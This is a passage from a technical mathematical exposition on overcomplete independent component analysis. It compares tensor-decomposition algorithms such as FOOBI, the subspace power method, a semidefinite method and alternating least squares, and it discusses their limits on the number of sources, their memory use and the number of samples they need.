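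$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2} - \binom n4 = \frac{n^2(n^2-1)}{12}$$

dimensions, so FOOBI requires

$$R(R-1) \le \frac{n^2(n^2-1)}{6}.$$

The limit is 41 sources for ten measurements, and 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20 and 26 for two to eight measurements. De Lathauwer and Castaing list the same numbers for two to eight measurements for their covariance method, which uses a variant of the same technique. This is why their limits fall below $n(n-1)/2$ from seven measurements on. The count only rules out larger numbers of sources. For real mixtures, De Lathauwer and colleagues state their general formula as a conjecture and give an algorithm that computes the limit for any particular $n$.

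A second version, FOOBI-2, uses a different test for rank one and finds $Q$ by minimizing the diagonals of a set of matrices. It allows up to $n(n+1)/2$ sources if the decomposition is unique, but all the $\lambda_j$ must have the same sign.

In simulations with four sensors, five or six sources and 5,000 samples, the two versions were almost equally accurate. Both beat BIRTH, which uses sixth-order cumulants and took about 40 times as long. BIRTH was more reliable only when two columns of the mixing matrix were nearly parallel, since higher powers of two vectors are easier to tell apart.

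### The subspace power method

Instead of solving for all the rank-one matrices at once, one can look for them one at a time. This is the approach of Kileel and Pereira (2019), in *Subspace Power Method for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition and Generalized PCA*. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto $\mathcal A$. For a unit vector $x$, the function

$$f(x) = \|P(xx^{\mathsf T})\|^2$$

is at most 1, and it equals 1 exactly when $xx^{\mathsf T}$ lies in $\mathcal A$. The algorithm starts from a random $x$ and repeats

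$$x \leftarrow \frac{P(xx^{\mathsf T})\,x + \tfrac12 x}{\|P(xx^{\mathsf T})\,x + \tfrac12 x\|} .$$

Each step increases $f$ or leaves it unchanged. Kileel and Pereira prove that the iteration converges from every starting point, and that it converges exponentially fast near a true column. They do not prove that it always ends at a column, and in one of their examples, with four measurements and five sources, $f$ has a local maximum below 1. A final value of $f$ below 1 reveals such a failure, and the iteration can then be restarted from another random vector.

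After finding $a_j$, the algorithm computes and subtracts the one multiple of $a_j^{\otimes 4}$ that lowers the rank of $F$, then continues with a smaller space. Subtracting the best rank-one approximation of the original tensor instead would not work. *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (Wang, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approximation need not be a term of the decomposition, and that subtracting it can raise the rank. The algorithm avoids this problem by searching $\mathcal A$.

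Kileel and Pereira tested how often bad maxima occur with $n = 20$ measurements, where the limit $n(n-1)/2$ is 190. They ran the iteration 10,000 times for each of several numbers of sources. It always found a column with fewer than 140 sources and succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time with 170. The success rate fell sharply between 170 and 190.

The same method works at higher even orders. For ten measurements and order six, it can recover at most 210 directions, although the tensor determines 500. It works less well at odd orders because the unfolding is not square. At order three, the extracted space has at most $n$ dimensions, so the method can recover at most ten of the 21 identifiable directions.

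Wang and Seigal use this algorithm in the fourth-order step of their method for mixtures with one Gaussian source. The 2025 extension also handles condition tensors, but with ten measurements and ten conditions it recovers at most ten directions.

### From directions to whole subspaces

When the sources are subspaces and their cumulants are generic, $\mathcal A$ contains $xx^{\mathsf T}$ for every $x$ in each subspace, so $f$ equals 1 for every direction in each subspace. The same happens when three scalar sources lie in one plane, because their three matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ already span all symmetric matrices on that plane. A circle and three features in the same plane therefore both make $f$ equal 1 in every direction of that plane, so $f$ does not distinguish them.

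Kileel and Pereira extend their method to this case. The iteration finds one vector in one of the subspaces, and a further step finds the rest of that subspace. Each matrix $B$ perpendicular to $\mathcal A$ gives an equation $x^{\mathsf T}Bx = 0$ that holds for every $x$ in any of the subspaces. Linearising these equations at the vector found by the iteration gives the subspace that contains it.

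Two planes in four dimensions show how this works. Let $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ span one plane and the other two coordinate vectors span the other. The equations are then

$$x_1x_3 = x_1x_4 = x_2x_3 = x_2x_4 = 0 .$$

Suppose the iteration stops at $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. A small change in $x_3$ or $x_4$ violates the equations to first order, while changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not. The permitted changes form exactly the first plane, so they determine both the position and the dimension of the subspace. The step can fail if the vector lies in two subspaces.

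It is harder to say how many subspaces this method can find. A subspace of dimension $L$ adds $L(L+1)/2$ dimensions to $\mathcal A$, so a count of dimensions suggests the limit

$$R\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2} \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

or 15 planes for ten measurements. Kileel and Pereira warn that the question is subtle even for generic subspaces, and the count can indeed be wrong. Three generic planes in five dimensions satisfy it. But the first two planes together span four dimensions, which the third plane must meet in a line. A vector on that line has the form $w_1 + w_2$, with $w_1$ in the first plane and $w_2$ in the second. Since $\mathcal A$ contains the matrices $xx^{\mathsf T}$ for $x = w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_1+w_2$, it contains them for every $x$ in the plane spanned by $w_1$ and $w_2$. The algorithm can therefore return a fourth plane that corresponds to no source. In six or more dimensions,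 three generic planes never have this arrangement.

If $\mathcal A$ has its full dimension and contains no unwanted rank-one matrices, the decomposition is unique among those with at most $R$ subspaces of dimension $L$, because any other such decomposition would produce the same $\mathcal A$ and hence the same subspaces. Checking these two conditions tests uniqueness for a particular dataset without assuming that its subspaces are generic. If either condition fails at order four, Kileel and Pereira suggest trying order six and higher, since every fixed set of subspaces satisfies both at a high enough order.

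### The semidefinite method

The space $\mathcal A$ can also come from second-order statistics, without any fourth-order cumulants. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, choose random vectors $t$ and compute the matrix of second derivatives of the cumulant generating function at each of them. For data with mean zero, this matrix is the covariance at $t = 0$. At any other $t$ it is the covariance after giving each observation a weight proportional to $e^{t^{\mathsf T}x}$. For independent scalar sources it equals

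$$\sum_{j=1}^R K_{s_j}''(a_j^{\mathsf T}t)\; a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

The reweighting changes the variance of each source but not the mixing matrix, as a change of conditions would, so a single dataset can supply any number of conditions. More than $R$ random choices of $t$ are normally enough to span $\mathcal A$.

The method finds a rank-one matrix in this space by solving a semidefinite program, which is a convex optimization problem over matrices without negative eigenvalues. For a random matrix $G$, the program maximises $\langle G, B\rangle$, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, over all $B$ in $\mathcal A$ that have trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. If the columns have length 1, each $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ is a corner of the set of allowed matrices, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. The method works if the solution is one of these corners, but fails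 if it is a corner of higher rank. Different choices of $G$ lead to different columns.

In tests with $n = 10$ to $50$ measurements, the program returned a true column whenever the number of sources $R$ was below about $n^2/4$. The paper conjectures that this is the limit, which would be 25 sources for ten measurements. It proves a weaker result, for random columns with $R$ up to about $2n\log n$. With an exact $\mathcal A$ and ten measurements, the method matched or outperformed FOOBI below $n^2/4$ but deteriorated near that value.

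Its main advantage is that it can handle large problems. Podosinnikova and colleagues used it to estimate 150 columns from 6.76 million image patches of 49 pixels each in about two hours on a laptop. They could not run FOOBI on a problem of this size.

The second derivatives are useful for subspace sources too. Source $r$ contributes $A_r\,K_{s_r}''(A_r^{\mathsf T}t)\,A_r^{\mathsf T}$, where $K_{s_r}''$ is an $L$-by-$L$ matrix that varies with $t$ by more than a scale factor. Enough values of $t$ give the same space $\mathcal A$ as the fourth-order tensor, and the block version of the subspace power method can then use this space. Ordinary covariance matrices measured under different conditions would also work if the covariance within each source varies freely between conditions. This extends the recovery of such sources to overcomplete mixtures, but 15 planes would need at least 45 conditions.

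### Joint block diagonalization

If the conditions change only the strengths of the sources, Domanov and De Lathauwer reduce the problem to joint block diagonalization, which ends in an eigenvalue calculation. Take a vector $f$ of $n$ numbers and multiply every covariance matrix by it. The products form the columns of a matrix

$$T(f) = (C_1f, \dots, C_mf) = \sum_{r=1}^R (E_rf)\,c_r^{\mathsf T}.$$

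If $f$ is perpendicular to every subspace except one, only one term remains, so $T(f)$ has rank one and its rows are multiples of the profile $c_r$. The algorithm therefore looks for all $f$ that make the 2-by-2 minors of $T(f)$ zero. As in FOOBI, these equations are quadratic and become linear when a symmetric matrix $V$ replaces $ff^{\mathsf T}$.

Let $d_r$ be the dimension of the space of vectors perpendicular to every subspace except the $r$-th. If the linear equations have no false solutions, every solution has the form $V = NDN^{\mathsf T}$, where $D$ is block diagonal with blocks of sizes $d_1, \dots, d_R$. Solving the equations $UV = VU^{\mathsf T}$ for $U$, as in the earlier method for sources that change shape, then gives $R$. The sizes $d_r$ are the multiplicities of the eigenvalues of a random solution $U$.

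For generic subspaces, $d_r$ equals $n$ minus the total dimension of the other subspaces. Solving for the dimensions $L_r$ gives

$$L_r = d_r + \frac{n - \sum_k d_k}{R-1} .$$

With nine measurements and five planes, each $d_r$ is $9 - 8 = 1$, and the formula gives $1 + (9-5)/4 = 2$. The number of subspaces and their dimensions do not have to be known in advance.

Once the profiles are known, the matrices $E_r$ follow from linear equations if there are at least as many independent profiles as subspaces. Otherwise, one can remove some of the subspaces first. For five planes under three conditions, two independent weightings of the conditions cancel a chosen plane. The two resulting matrices contain only the other four planes, which have eight independent dimensions, and the eigenvalue method for two covariance matrices separates them. Repeating this with a different plane removed gives the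 fifth.

The method requires every $d_r$ to be at least one, so the source dimensions can only slightly outnumber the measurements. It also takes a lot of computation, with the number of operations growing as $m^2n^6$. Domanov and De Lathauwer describe the algorithm as a proof of concept.

With noise, the only exact solutions for $U$ are multiples of the identity, so the algorithm has to use approximate ones. Domanov and De Lathauwer tested this on tensors of two sizes that lacked the symmetry of covariance matrices, and they gave the algorithm the number of terms and their total dimension. The table shows the number of trials out of 100 in which the algorithm found the correct dimension of every term. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, the noise has about 3 per cent of the signal's energy, and at 30 decibels it has 0.1 per cent.

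| Signal-to-noise ratio | Dimensions 2, 3, 4 | Dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 dB | 63 | 54 |
| 20 dB | 79 | 73 |
| 25 dB | 89 | 88 |
| 30 dB | 96 | 96 |
| 35 dB | 100 | 100 |

The first group excluded tensors with badly conditioned unfoldings, so such tensors may need an even higher ratio. In practice, one would also have to estimate the number of terms from the noisy data.

### Alternating least squares

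Most practical software instead minimises the squared difference between the tensor and a model of it. For a condition tensor with rank-$(L,L,1)$ terms, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{k=1}^m \Big\| C_k - \sum_{r=1}^R c_{kr}A_rB_r^{\mathsf T} \Big\|^2 .$$

Alternating least squares (ALS) cycles through the three sets of unknowns, solving for one while holding the other two fixed. Each step is a linear least-squares problem, and the error never increases. ALS applies to any type of block term and has no built-in limit on $R$. For covariances, $A_r$ and $B_r$ should have the same column space, but plain ALS updates them separately and does not enforce this.

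Convergence can be very slow when a change in one set of unknowns can almost cancel the effect of a change in another, as happens when two terms are similar. If the correlation between the two effects is $\rho$, each round of updates near a solution multiplies the distance to it by $\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.99$, each additional correct digit takes about 115 rounds.

ALS can also stop at a local minimum. With noisy data this is hard to detect, because the minimum least-squares error is unknown, whereas a failed run of the subspace power method ends with $f < 1$. The usual remedy is to run ALS from many starting points and keep the best fit, though that fit may still be wrong.

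Sometimes there is no best fit to find. For two vectors $p$ and $q$ that are not parallel, consider

$$\tau\Big(p + \frac{q}{\tau}\Big)^{\otimes 3} - \tau\,p^{\otimes 3} .$$

As $\tau$ grows, this sum of two rank-one terms approaches $p\otimes p\otimes q + p\otimes q\otimes p + q\otimes p\otimes p$, a tensor of rank three. If we fit two terms to that tensor, the error approaches zero while the terms grow without limit and nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues point out that methods that extract one term at a time avoid this problem, because a limit of rank-one tensors has rank at most one.

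A wrong value of $L$ causes errors that are harder to notice. A source may have equal variance in every direction of a plane. If the model gives that source one term with $L = 1$, every line in the plane fits equally well, and ALS returns an arbitrary one. If $L$ is too large and the conditions change the shapes of the sources, a single four-dimensional term can fit two planes. The spare term then fits noise, which makes the total error misleadingly low.

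For these reasons ALS is safest as a final refinement, starting from the output of an algebraic method. Some questions can be answered without computing a decomposition. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2019), in *From computation to comparison of tensor decompositions*, note that computing block terms can be computationally demanding and ill-conditioned. They show that, under certain assumptions, comparing the column spaces of two tensors' unfoldings is enough to tell whether the tensors consist of the same terms up to scale.

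### What polynomial-time algorithms reach

According to Kileel and Pereira, researchers in theoretical computer science expect efficient algorithms to decompose random tensors up to a rank of about the square root of the number of entries, but not substantially beyond it. For order-four tensors, this limit is a constant times $n^2$, while uniqueness holds up to a rank of about $n^3/24$. The limit on efficient algorithms is a conjecture, so it does not rule out a better one.

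The gap is small for ten measurements, where the subspace power method can recover 45 of the 71 directions that the tensor determines. In general, the tensor determines about $n/12$ times as many directions as the method can recover. At $n = 768$, the method can recover at most 294,528 directions, about one in 65 of those the tensor determines. For planes, the dimension count gives a limit of 98,176, while about 9.5 million are guaranteed to be unique.

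Running times have been proved for block versions, but those versions do not quite match the problem of recovering planes. The algorithm from *Computing linear sections of varieties* applies to condition tensors with independent profiles, within the bound mentioned earlier.

For single tensors, *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (Garg, Kayal and Saha, 2020) gives an algorithm that recovers the terms of a sum of $R$ powers of degree-$t$ polynomials in time polynomial in $(nR)^t$. With $t = 1$ this is ordinary symmetric tensor decomposition. With $t = 2$ the terms are powers of quadratics, the form that rotation-symmetric sources produce.

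The theorem requires the number of measurements $n$ to exceed the square of the tensor's order, so a sixth-order tensor needs at least 37. It also excludes a set of degenerate quadratics. This set may include the quadratic given by a circular source in a plane, which has rank two instead of full rank.

*Learning Arithmetic Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (2023) adapts this framework to polynomials known only approximately. One application is subspace clustering, where each observation lies near one of several subspaces instead of being a sum of contributions from all of them. Kileel and Pereira show that, apart from the noise, the moments of such data have the same block form as the cumulants of subspace sources. The clustering result is therefore relevant to noisy block decompositions, although the data come from a different model.

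### Memory

Storage is often a tighter limit than the algebra. A fourth-order cumulant tensor on 768 measurements has $1.46\times10^{10}$ distinct entries, which take 58 GB in single precision. On 4,096 measurements it has about $1.2\times10^{13}$, which take 47 TB. The square unfolding takes about six times as much space, even without duplicate rows and columns, because it still repeats entries.

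FOOBI needs far more memory and time. Podosinnikova and colleagues report that, for $n$ measurements and $R$ sources, its memory use grows like $n^4R^2 + R^4$ and its running time includes a term in $R^6$. With 768 measurements and only 1,000 sources, $n^4R^2$ is already about $3.5\times10^{17}$.

One can avoid forming the tensor by computing only its effect on a matrix. For data with mean zero and covariance $C$, multiplying $F$ by a symmetric matrix $X$ gives

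$$\mathbb E\big[(x^{\mathsf T}Xx)\,xx^{\mathsf T}\big] - \langle C, X\rangle\, C - 2\,CXC .$$

One pass through the data is enough to estimate a product with $F$, using memory for a few $n$-by-$n$ matrices. Standard iterative eigenvalue algorithms need only such products, so they can find a basis of $\mathcal A$ without storing $F$. The subspace power method can then work from the basis alone, and each step takes time proportional to $Rn^2$. The second derivatives used in the semidefinite method also give $\mathcal A$.

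These approaches save memory only when $R$ is moderate. At $n = 768$, each basis matrix takes 1.2 MB, so 1,000 take 1.2 GB and 10,000 take 12 GB. Beyond about 49,000 matrices, the basis is larger than the tensor. At $n = 4{,}096$, each matrix takes 34 MB, so 1,000 take 34 GB. For subspace sources, the basis contains $L(L+1)/2$ matrices per source, so 1,000 ten-dimensional subspaces require 55,000 matrices.

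The next table compares the methods for ten measurements.

| Method | Input | Limit on $R$ for $n = 10$ | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOOBI | Fourth-order cumulant | 41 directions | Runs out of memory |
| FOOBI-2 | Fourth-order cumulant | 55 directions, if unique | Sources with cumulants of opposite sign |
| Subspace power method | Cumulant of even order | 45 directions at order four | Local maxima close to the limit |
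| Block version of the power method | Fourth-order cumulant, or many covariances | About 15 planes, from a dimension count | Intersecting subspaces, or planes that match no source |
| Semidefinite method | Reweighted covariances | 25 directions, conjectured | Solution of rank above one |
| Joint block diagonalization | Condition tensor | 5 planes | Wrong dimensions when noise is strong |
| Alternating least squares | Any tensor | None built in | Slow convergence, local minima, diverging terms, wrong $L$ |

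## How many samples the estimate needs

With finite data, how well the columns can be estimated depends on the size of the sampling error relative to the differences that identify them. When ten sources are mixed into two measurements, determining a single unknown angle can take more than 60 million observations, even if everything else about the mixture is known. Well-separated columns in a high-dimensional space can be much easier to estimate.

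### The error of one cumulant

Let $N$ be the number of independent observations. For a symmetric source $s$ with variance 1, the usual estimate of the fourth cumulant is the average of $s^4$ minus three times the squared average of $s^2$. For large $N$ its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s^4 - 6s^2)}{N}.$$

The eighth moment of the source therefore controls the error. The table applies this formula to several sources, all scaled to variance 1.

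| Source | Fourth cumulant | Standard error times $\sqrt N$ | Observations for a 10% error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform | −1.2 | 3.1 | 690 |
| Nonzero in 1 of 10 observations | 7 | 12 | 290 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 3 | 41 | 18,400 |
| Nonzero in 1 of 1,000 observations | 997 | 31,400 | 99,300 |

The rarest source has by far the largest cumulant, but it takes the most data to estimate. Only observations in which it is active provide much information about it, and reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 100 of them.

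Sources with heavier tails need more samples. A Student $t$ source with five degrees of freedom has a fourth cumulant of 6 but no eighth moment, so the formula gives an infinite variance. The error shrinks only like $N^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many observations instead of four.

Higher-order cumulants also need more samples to estimate accurately. For Gaussian data with variance 1, the sample cumulant of order $d$ has variance of about $d!/N$. This is $24/N$ at order four and $720/N$ at order six, the order that distinguishes a circle from three lines.

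### The error of a whole tensor

A decomposition needs the cumulant in every direction, and the worst direction can have a much larger error than a typical one. Suppose we have whitened the measurements, and let $u$ be the unit vector along one observation $x_1$. The squared length of $x_1$ is about $n$, so $(u^{\mathsf T}x_1)^4$ is about $n^2$, and this single observation adds about $n^2/N$ to the sample fourth moment along $u$. With $n = 100$ measurements and $N = 10{,}000$ observations, every observation creates a spurious cumulant of about 1 in its own direction.

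Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, prove that for square mixtures with $N$ well below $n^2$, the direction with the largest sample fourth cumulant is nearly perpendicular to every true column. No optimisation algorithm can fix this, because even the exact maximiser is wrong.

A better estimate exists in principle. Auddy and Yuan show that $N$ of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ is necessary and sufficient to find every column to within an angle whose sine is $\varepsilon$, if the sources have slightly more than eight finite moments and fourth cumulants bounded away from zero. Their optimal method robustly estimates the fourth moment in up to $9^n$ directions, which is about 3.5 billion for ten measurements. They also prove that no estimator computable as a low-degree polynomial in the data succeeds with fewer than $n^2$ observations, up to logarithmic factors.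 Many standard algorithms belong to this class. Above $n^2$ observations, a practical algorithm they give attains the optimal error.

Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference*, study cumulant tensors without assuming independence or low rank. If the tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones, the worst-direction error of the sample cumulant tensor of order $d$ is at most a constant times

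$$\max\left(\frac{n^{d/2}}{N},\ \sqrt{\frac nN}\right).$$

The first term becomes small once $N$ is well above $n^2$ at order four, or $n^3$ at order six. With exponential tails, the average fourth-order error can be larger by a factor of order $(\log N)^2$ when the first term dominates. Checking how good an estimate is is also hard, because computing the size of a tensor in its worst direction is NP-hard.

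A common rule of thumb is to use $n^4$ observations, which amounts to controlling the total error over all the entries. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses this rule to explain why JADE, a standard fourth-order algorithm, did badly on 30 measurements with 10,000 observations, since the rule requires 810,000. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because 10,000 is well above $n^2 = 900$.

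Each source also contributes a weaker signal when the mixture is overcomplete. If $R$ sources of variance 1 are mixed into $n$ whitened measurements, the squared lengths of their columns add up to $n$. A source with fourth cumulant $\kappa$ and a column of average squared length $n/R$ then contributes a rank-one term of size $\kappa(n/R)^2$. With ten measurements and 40 sources, this is $\kappa/16$. If the error falls like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ observations, matching the relative accuracy for ten sources takes 256 times as many observations.

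### Ten sources in a plane

Xiao and colleagues isolate the effect of crowding by making everything else about the mixture known. There are two measurements and $R$ columns of length $\sqrt{2/R}$, spaced $\pi/R$ apart. Each source has the density

$$\phi(s)\left[1 + \frac{a}{24}(s^4 - 6s^2 + 3)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $a$, between 0 and 4, is the fourth cumulant. The only unknown is a common rotation of the columns, which is identifiable up to the spacing.

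An estimator succeeds if its error is below a quarter of the spacing with probability at least $3/4$, whatever the true rotation. This is a modest target, since a random guess achieves that accuracy half the time. Let $N^*$ be the smallest number of observations for which some estimator succeeds. To bound it, Xiao and colleagues compare the densities $p$ and $p'$ of the measurements at two rotations half a spacing apart. Their squared Hellinger distance is

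$$H^2 = \int \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{p'(x)}\right)^2 dx,$$

and the theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{4H^2} \le N^* \le \left\lceil\frac{64}{H^2}\right\rceil .$$

The lower bound is proved by using the estimator as a test. A successful estimator distinguishes the two rotations with an error probability of at most $1/4$ for each, so the total variation distance between the distributions of the two datasets must be at least $1/2$. This distance is at most $\sqrt N H$, so $N$ must be at least $1/(4H^2)$.

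For ten sources with $a = 4$, the spacing is 18 degrees and the permitted error is 4.5 degrees. Numerical integration gives $H^2 \approx 4.15\times10^{-9}$, so the lower bound is about 60.3 million observations and the upper bound about 15.4 billion. The fourth cumulant is 0.6 in every direction, so the data are clearly non-Gaussian, but it contains no information about the rotation.

The order-$k$ cumulant in the direction at angle $\psi$ is proportional to the sum of $\cos^k(\alpha_j - \psi)$ over the column angles $\alpha_j$. Expanding the power gives sinusoids in $\psi$ with frequencies up to $k$. Summing over equally spaced columns cancels every sinusoid whose frequency is not a multiple of $2R$. When $k < 2R$, only the constant term remains, so rotating all the columns together does not change the cumulant.

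With ten sources, the first informative cumulant is therefore the twentieth. Rotating by half a spacing changes this cumulant by at most about 244, while its standard error is about $1.6\times10^9/\sqrt N$ even for Gaussian data. Reducing the standard error in one direction to the size of that change would take about 40 trillion observations.

The estimator behind the upper bound does much better because it uses the whole distribution. It writes each observation in polar coordinates $(r,\psi)$ and averages $B(r)e^{2iR\psi}$, whose phase gives the rotation. The weight $B(r)$ comes from the known density and prevents contributions from cancelling where the wave changes sign at some radii. In simulations with three, four and five sources and $N \approx 0.5/H^2$, this estimator succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent of trials, compared with 48 to 65 per cent without the weights. In these cases, the true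 requirement is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

At $a = 4$, the proved bounds imply that each additional source eventually multiplies the required number of observations by a factor between 4.6 and 10.7 on average. The computed distances for 24 to 56 sources suggest a factor between 10 and 11. With 56 sources, the lower bound is about $6\times10^{54}$ observations.

Gaussian noise makes the growth faster, although it leaves the higher cumulants unchanged. Adding noise of variance 1 to each measurement is equivalent to reducing $a$ from 4 to 1, which raises the factor per source to about 50.

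Exact equal spacing is a special case, because even the covariance can reveal the rotation if the columns are unevenly spaced by known amounts. Moving one of the ten columns by a known 5 degrees would reduce the number of observations needed to roughly 200,000, based on a calculation from Xiao and colleagues' variance bound. But the lower bound still applies to the worst case of any method that must handle unknown column angles, because those angles could be equally spaced.

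### Random directions in few dimensions

Crowding causes trouble without equal spacing too. Anderson, Belkin and colleagues (2013), in *The More, the Merrier*, draw about $k^2$ random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions. They prove that, with high probability, two disjoint subsets of these vectors can serve as the columns of two different mixing matrices whose measurements have almost the same distribution. The distance between the distributions is at most about

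$$e^{-C(k/\log k)^{1/n}}$$

for some constant $C > 0$, so the number of observations needed to distinguish them grows at least as fast as the reciprocal. The sources are scaled Poisson variables and the measurements contain Gaussian noise.

The proof starts from mixtures of Gaussians, in which each draw comes from one of many clusters. If the total number of draws is Poisson-distributed, the numbers of draws from each cluster are independent Poisson variables. When the draws are summed, these counts act as the independent sources and the cluster centres as the mixing columns. Two Gaussian mixtures that are hard to tell apart therefore give two overcomplete ICA models that are also hard to tell apart.

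The exponent shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. For $k = 1{,}000$, $(k/\log k)^{1/n}$ falls from about 12 in two dimensions to about 1.6 in ten. The theorem is a worst-case result, because Anderson and colleagues choose the two subsets and the source distributions to make the problem hard. It does not imply that most mixtures with random columns are as hard.

### What the smallest singular value measures

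In higher dimensions there is more room to keep columns apart. Scale the columns to length 1 and stack the entries of each $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ into a column of an $n^2$-by-$R$ matrix. Its smallest singular value is

$$\sigma = \min_{\sum_j c_j^2 = 1} \Big\| \sum_j c_j\, a_ja_j^{\mathsf T} \Big\| .$$

The fourth-order methods rely on the matrices being linearly independent, so they fail if $\sigma = 0$, when some nontrivial combination of the matrices is exactly zero. If $\sigma$ is small but positive, some combination is close to zero, and a small sampling error can make it indistinguishable from zero. For two columns at an angle $\delta$, $\sigma = \sin\delta$, which is 0.09 at 5 degrees.

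This gives a rough estimate of the data needed. As in the previous section, let $F$ be the square unfolding of the fourth-order cumulant tensor, and suppose that all the source cumulants have the same sign. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $F$ is then at least $\lambda\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest source cumulant in absolute value after rescaling the columns to length 1. To find the space $\mathcal A$ spanned by the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$, the error in $F$ must be smaller than this eigenvalue. Auddy and Yuan put the error of the sample tensor at about $n/\sqrt N$. With $\lambda = \kappa(n/R)^2$, the requirement becomes

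$$N \gg \frac{R^4}{n^2\kappa^2\sigma^4},$$

ignoring constants and heavy tails. Doubling the number of sources takes 16 times as many observations even if $\sigma$ stays the same. For ten measurements and 20 sources with $\kappa = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, the right side is about 7,000. Reducing the relative error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Random columns in high dimensions keep $\sigma$ large. The inner product of $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ and $a_ka_k^{\mathsf T}$ is $(a_j^{\mathsf T}a_k)^2$, which averages $1/n$, so the matrices are nearly perpendicular as long as $R$ is well below $n^2/2$. In the plane, the space of symmetric matrices is three-dimensional, so $\sigma = 0$ for any four columns. Ten columns in the plane require the ninth tensor power of each column instead of the second. If the ten columns are equally spaced, the smallest singular value of those powers is $\sqrt{10/2^9}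 \approx 0.14$. For $R$ equally spaced columns and the power $R-1$, it is $\sqrt{R/2^{R-1}}$, which shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows.

In *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013) prove a finite-sample guarantee that depends on this kind of conditioning. Their Fourier PCA algorithm uses higher derivatives of the second characteristic function at random points. For an even order $d$, let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix with columns $a_j^{\otimes d/2}$. If $\sigma$ is positive and every source has a sufficiently large cumulant at some order $k_j$ between $d$ and a fixed $k$, the algorithm recovers all the $a_j$. It needs a number of observations polynomial in quantities including $R^k$, $1/\sigma^k$ and the reciprocal of the desired accuracy. With $d = 4$ this covers up to $n(n+1)/2$ sources, and unknown Gaussian noise is allowed.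 Goyal and colleagues describe it as the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a finite-sample guarantee.

The guarantee is consistent with the exponential lower bounds because its factor $1/\sigma^k$ can be very large. Ten equally spaced columns in the plane need $d = 18$ and therefore $k \geq 19$, so this factor alone is about $10^{16}$.

Anderson and colleagues show that random noise usually keeps the conditioning from being arbitrarily bad. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to every entry of any $n(n-1)/2$ columns makes the smallest singular value for their second powers exceed $\tau^2/n^7$, except with probability of order $1/n$. For ten measurements this lower bound is only $10^{-7}\tau^2$, and the sample bound raises the reciprocal of the singular value to a high power. *Max vs Min* (2014) describes the earlier polynomial guarantees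 as impractical even for square mixtures of moderately high dimension. These guarantees establish that the number of samples need not be exponential, but they are of little use for planning an experiment.

### Subspace sources

None of these recovery guarantees covers overcomplete mixtures of subspaces, but the error bound of Tang and colleagues still applies because it assumes nothing about the tensor's structure. Subspace sources therefore do not make the cumulants harder to estimate, but how much the estimation error affects the recovered subspaces depends on how well conditioned those subspaces are.

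The smallest singular value extends to blocks. Each subspace contributes an orthonormal basis of the symmetric matrices on it, which has $L(L+1)/2$ elements, and these bases are stacked into one matrix. The smallest singular value of this matrix is at most $\sin\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in another. Two planes that nearly share a line are therefore badly conditioned, even if they otherwise point in different directions.

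The number of samples needed also depends on the dimension of the source. For a source uniformly distributed on a sphere in $L$ dimensions, with coordinates of variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue of its unfolded fourth cumulant has absolute value $4/(L+2)$. This is 1 for a circle and $1/3$ for a sphere in ten dimensions. With the same conditioning and measurement error, the ten-dimensional source needs about nine times as many observations as the circle.

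Estimating a plane can take far fewer samples than estimating the axes inside it. For square mixtures, Ribot and colleagues bound the error in the recovered axes by the error of the sample moments divided by the curvature of the fitting criterion at its minimum. When a source is almost circular, rotating its axes hardly changes the criterion, so the curvature is close to zero and estimating the axes takes a very large sample.

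Second-order methods avoid estimating fourth moments. Each covariance matrix in a condition tensor has an error of about $\sqrt{n/N}$ when the data have light tails, where $N$ is now the number of observations in that condition. But if two sources change strength in almost the same way across conditions, their profiles are nearly proportional and the decomposition becomes ill-conditioned.

Podosinnikova and colleagues argue that their reweighted covariances also need fewer samples than fourth cumulants. Choosing $t$ in the weights $e^{t^{\mathsf T}x}$ is a trade-off, because a small $t$ gives matrices close to the ordinary covariance, while a large $t$ concentrates the weight on a few observations. If $t^{\mathsf T}x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 2, the effective sample size is $e^{-4}N$, or about 2 per cent of the data.

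### Finding the number by simulation

Because the theorems leave out constants, the most reliable way to plan a study is to simulate data with known subspaces and try to recover them. For planes, one can draw $R$ random $n$-by-2 matrices, orthonormalise the columns of each, use them to mix independent two-dimensional sources, and add realistic noise. The simulated sources should match the expected ones in sparsity and tail weight, since the table above shows how strongly these affect the error.

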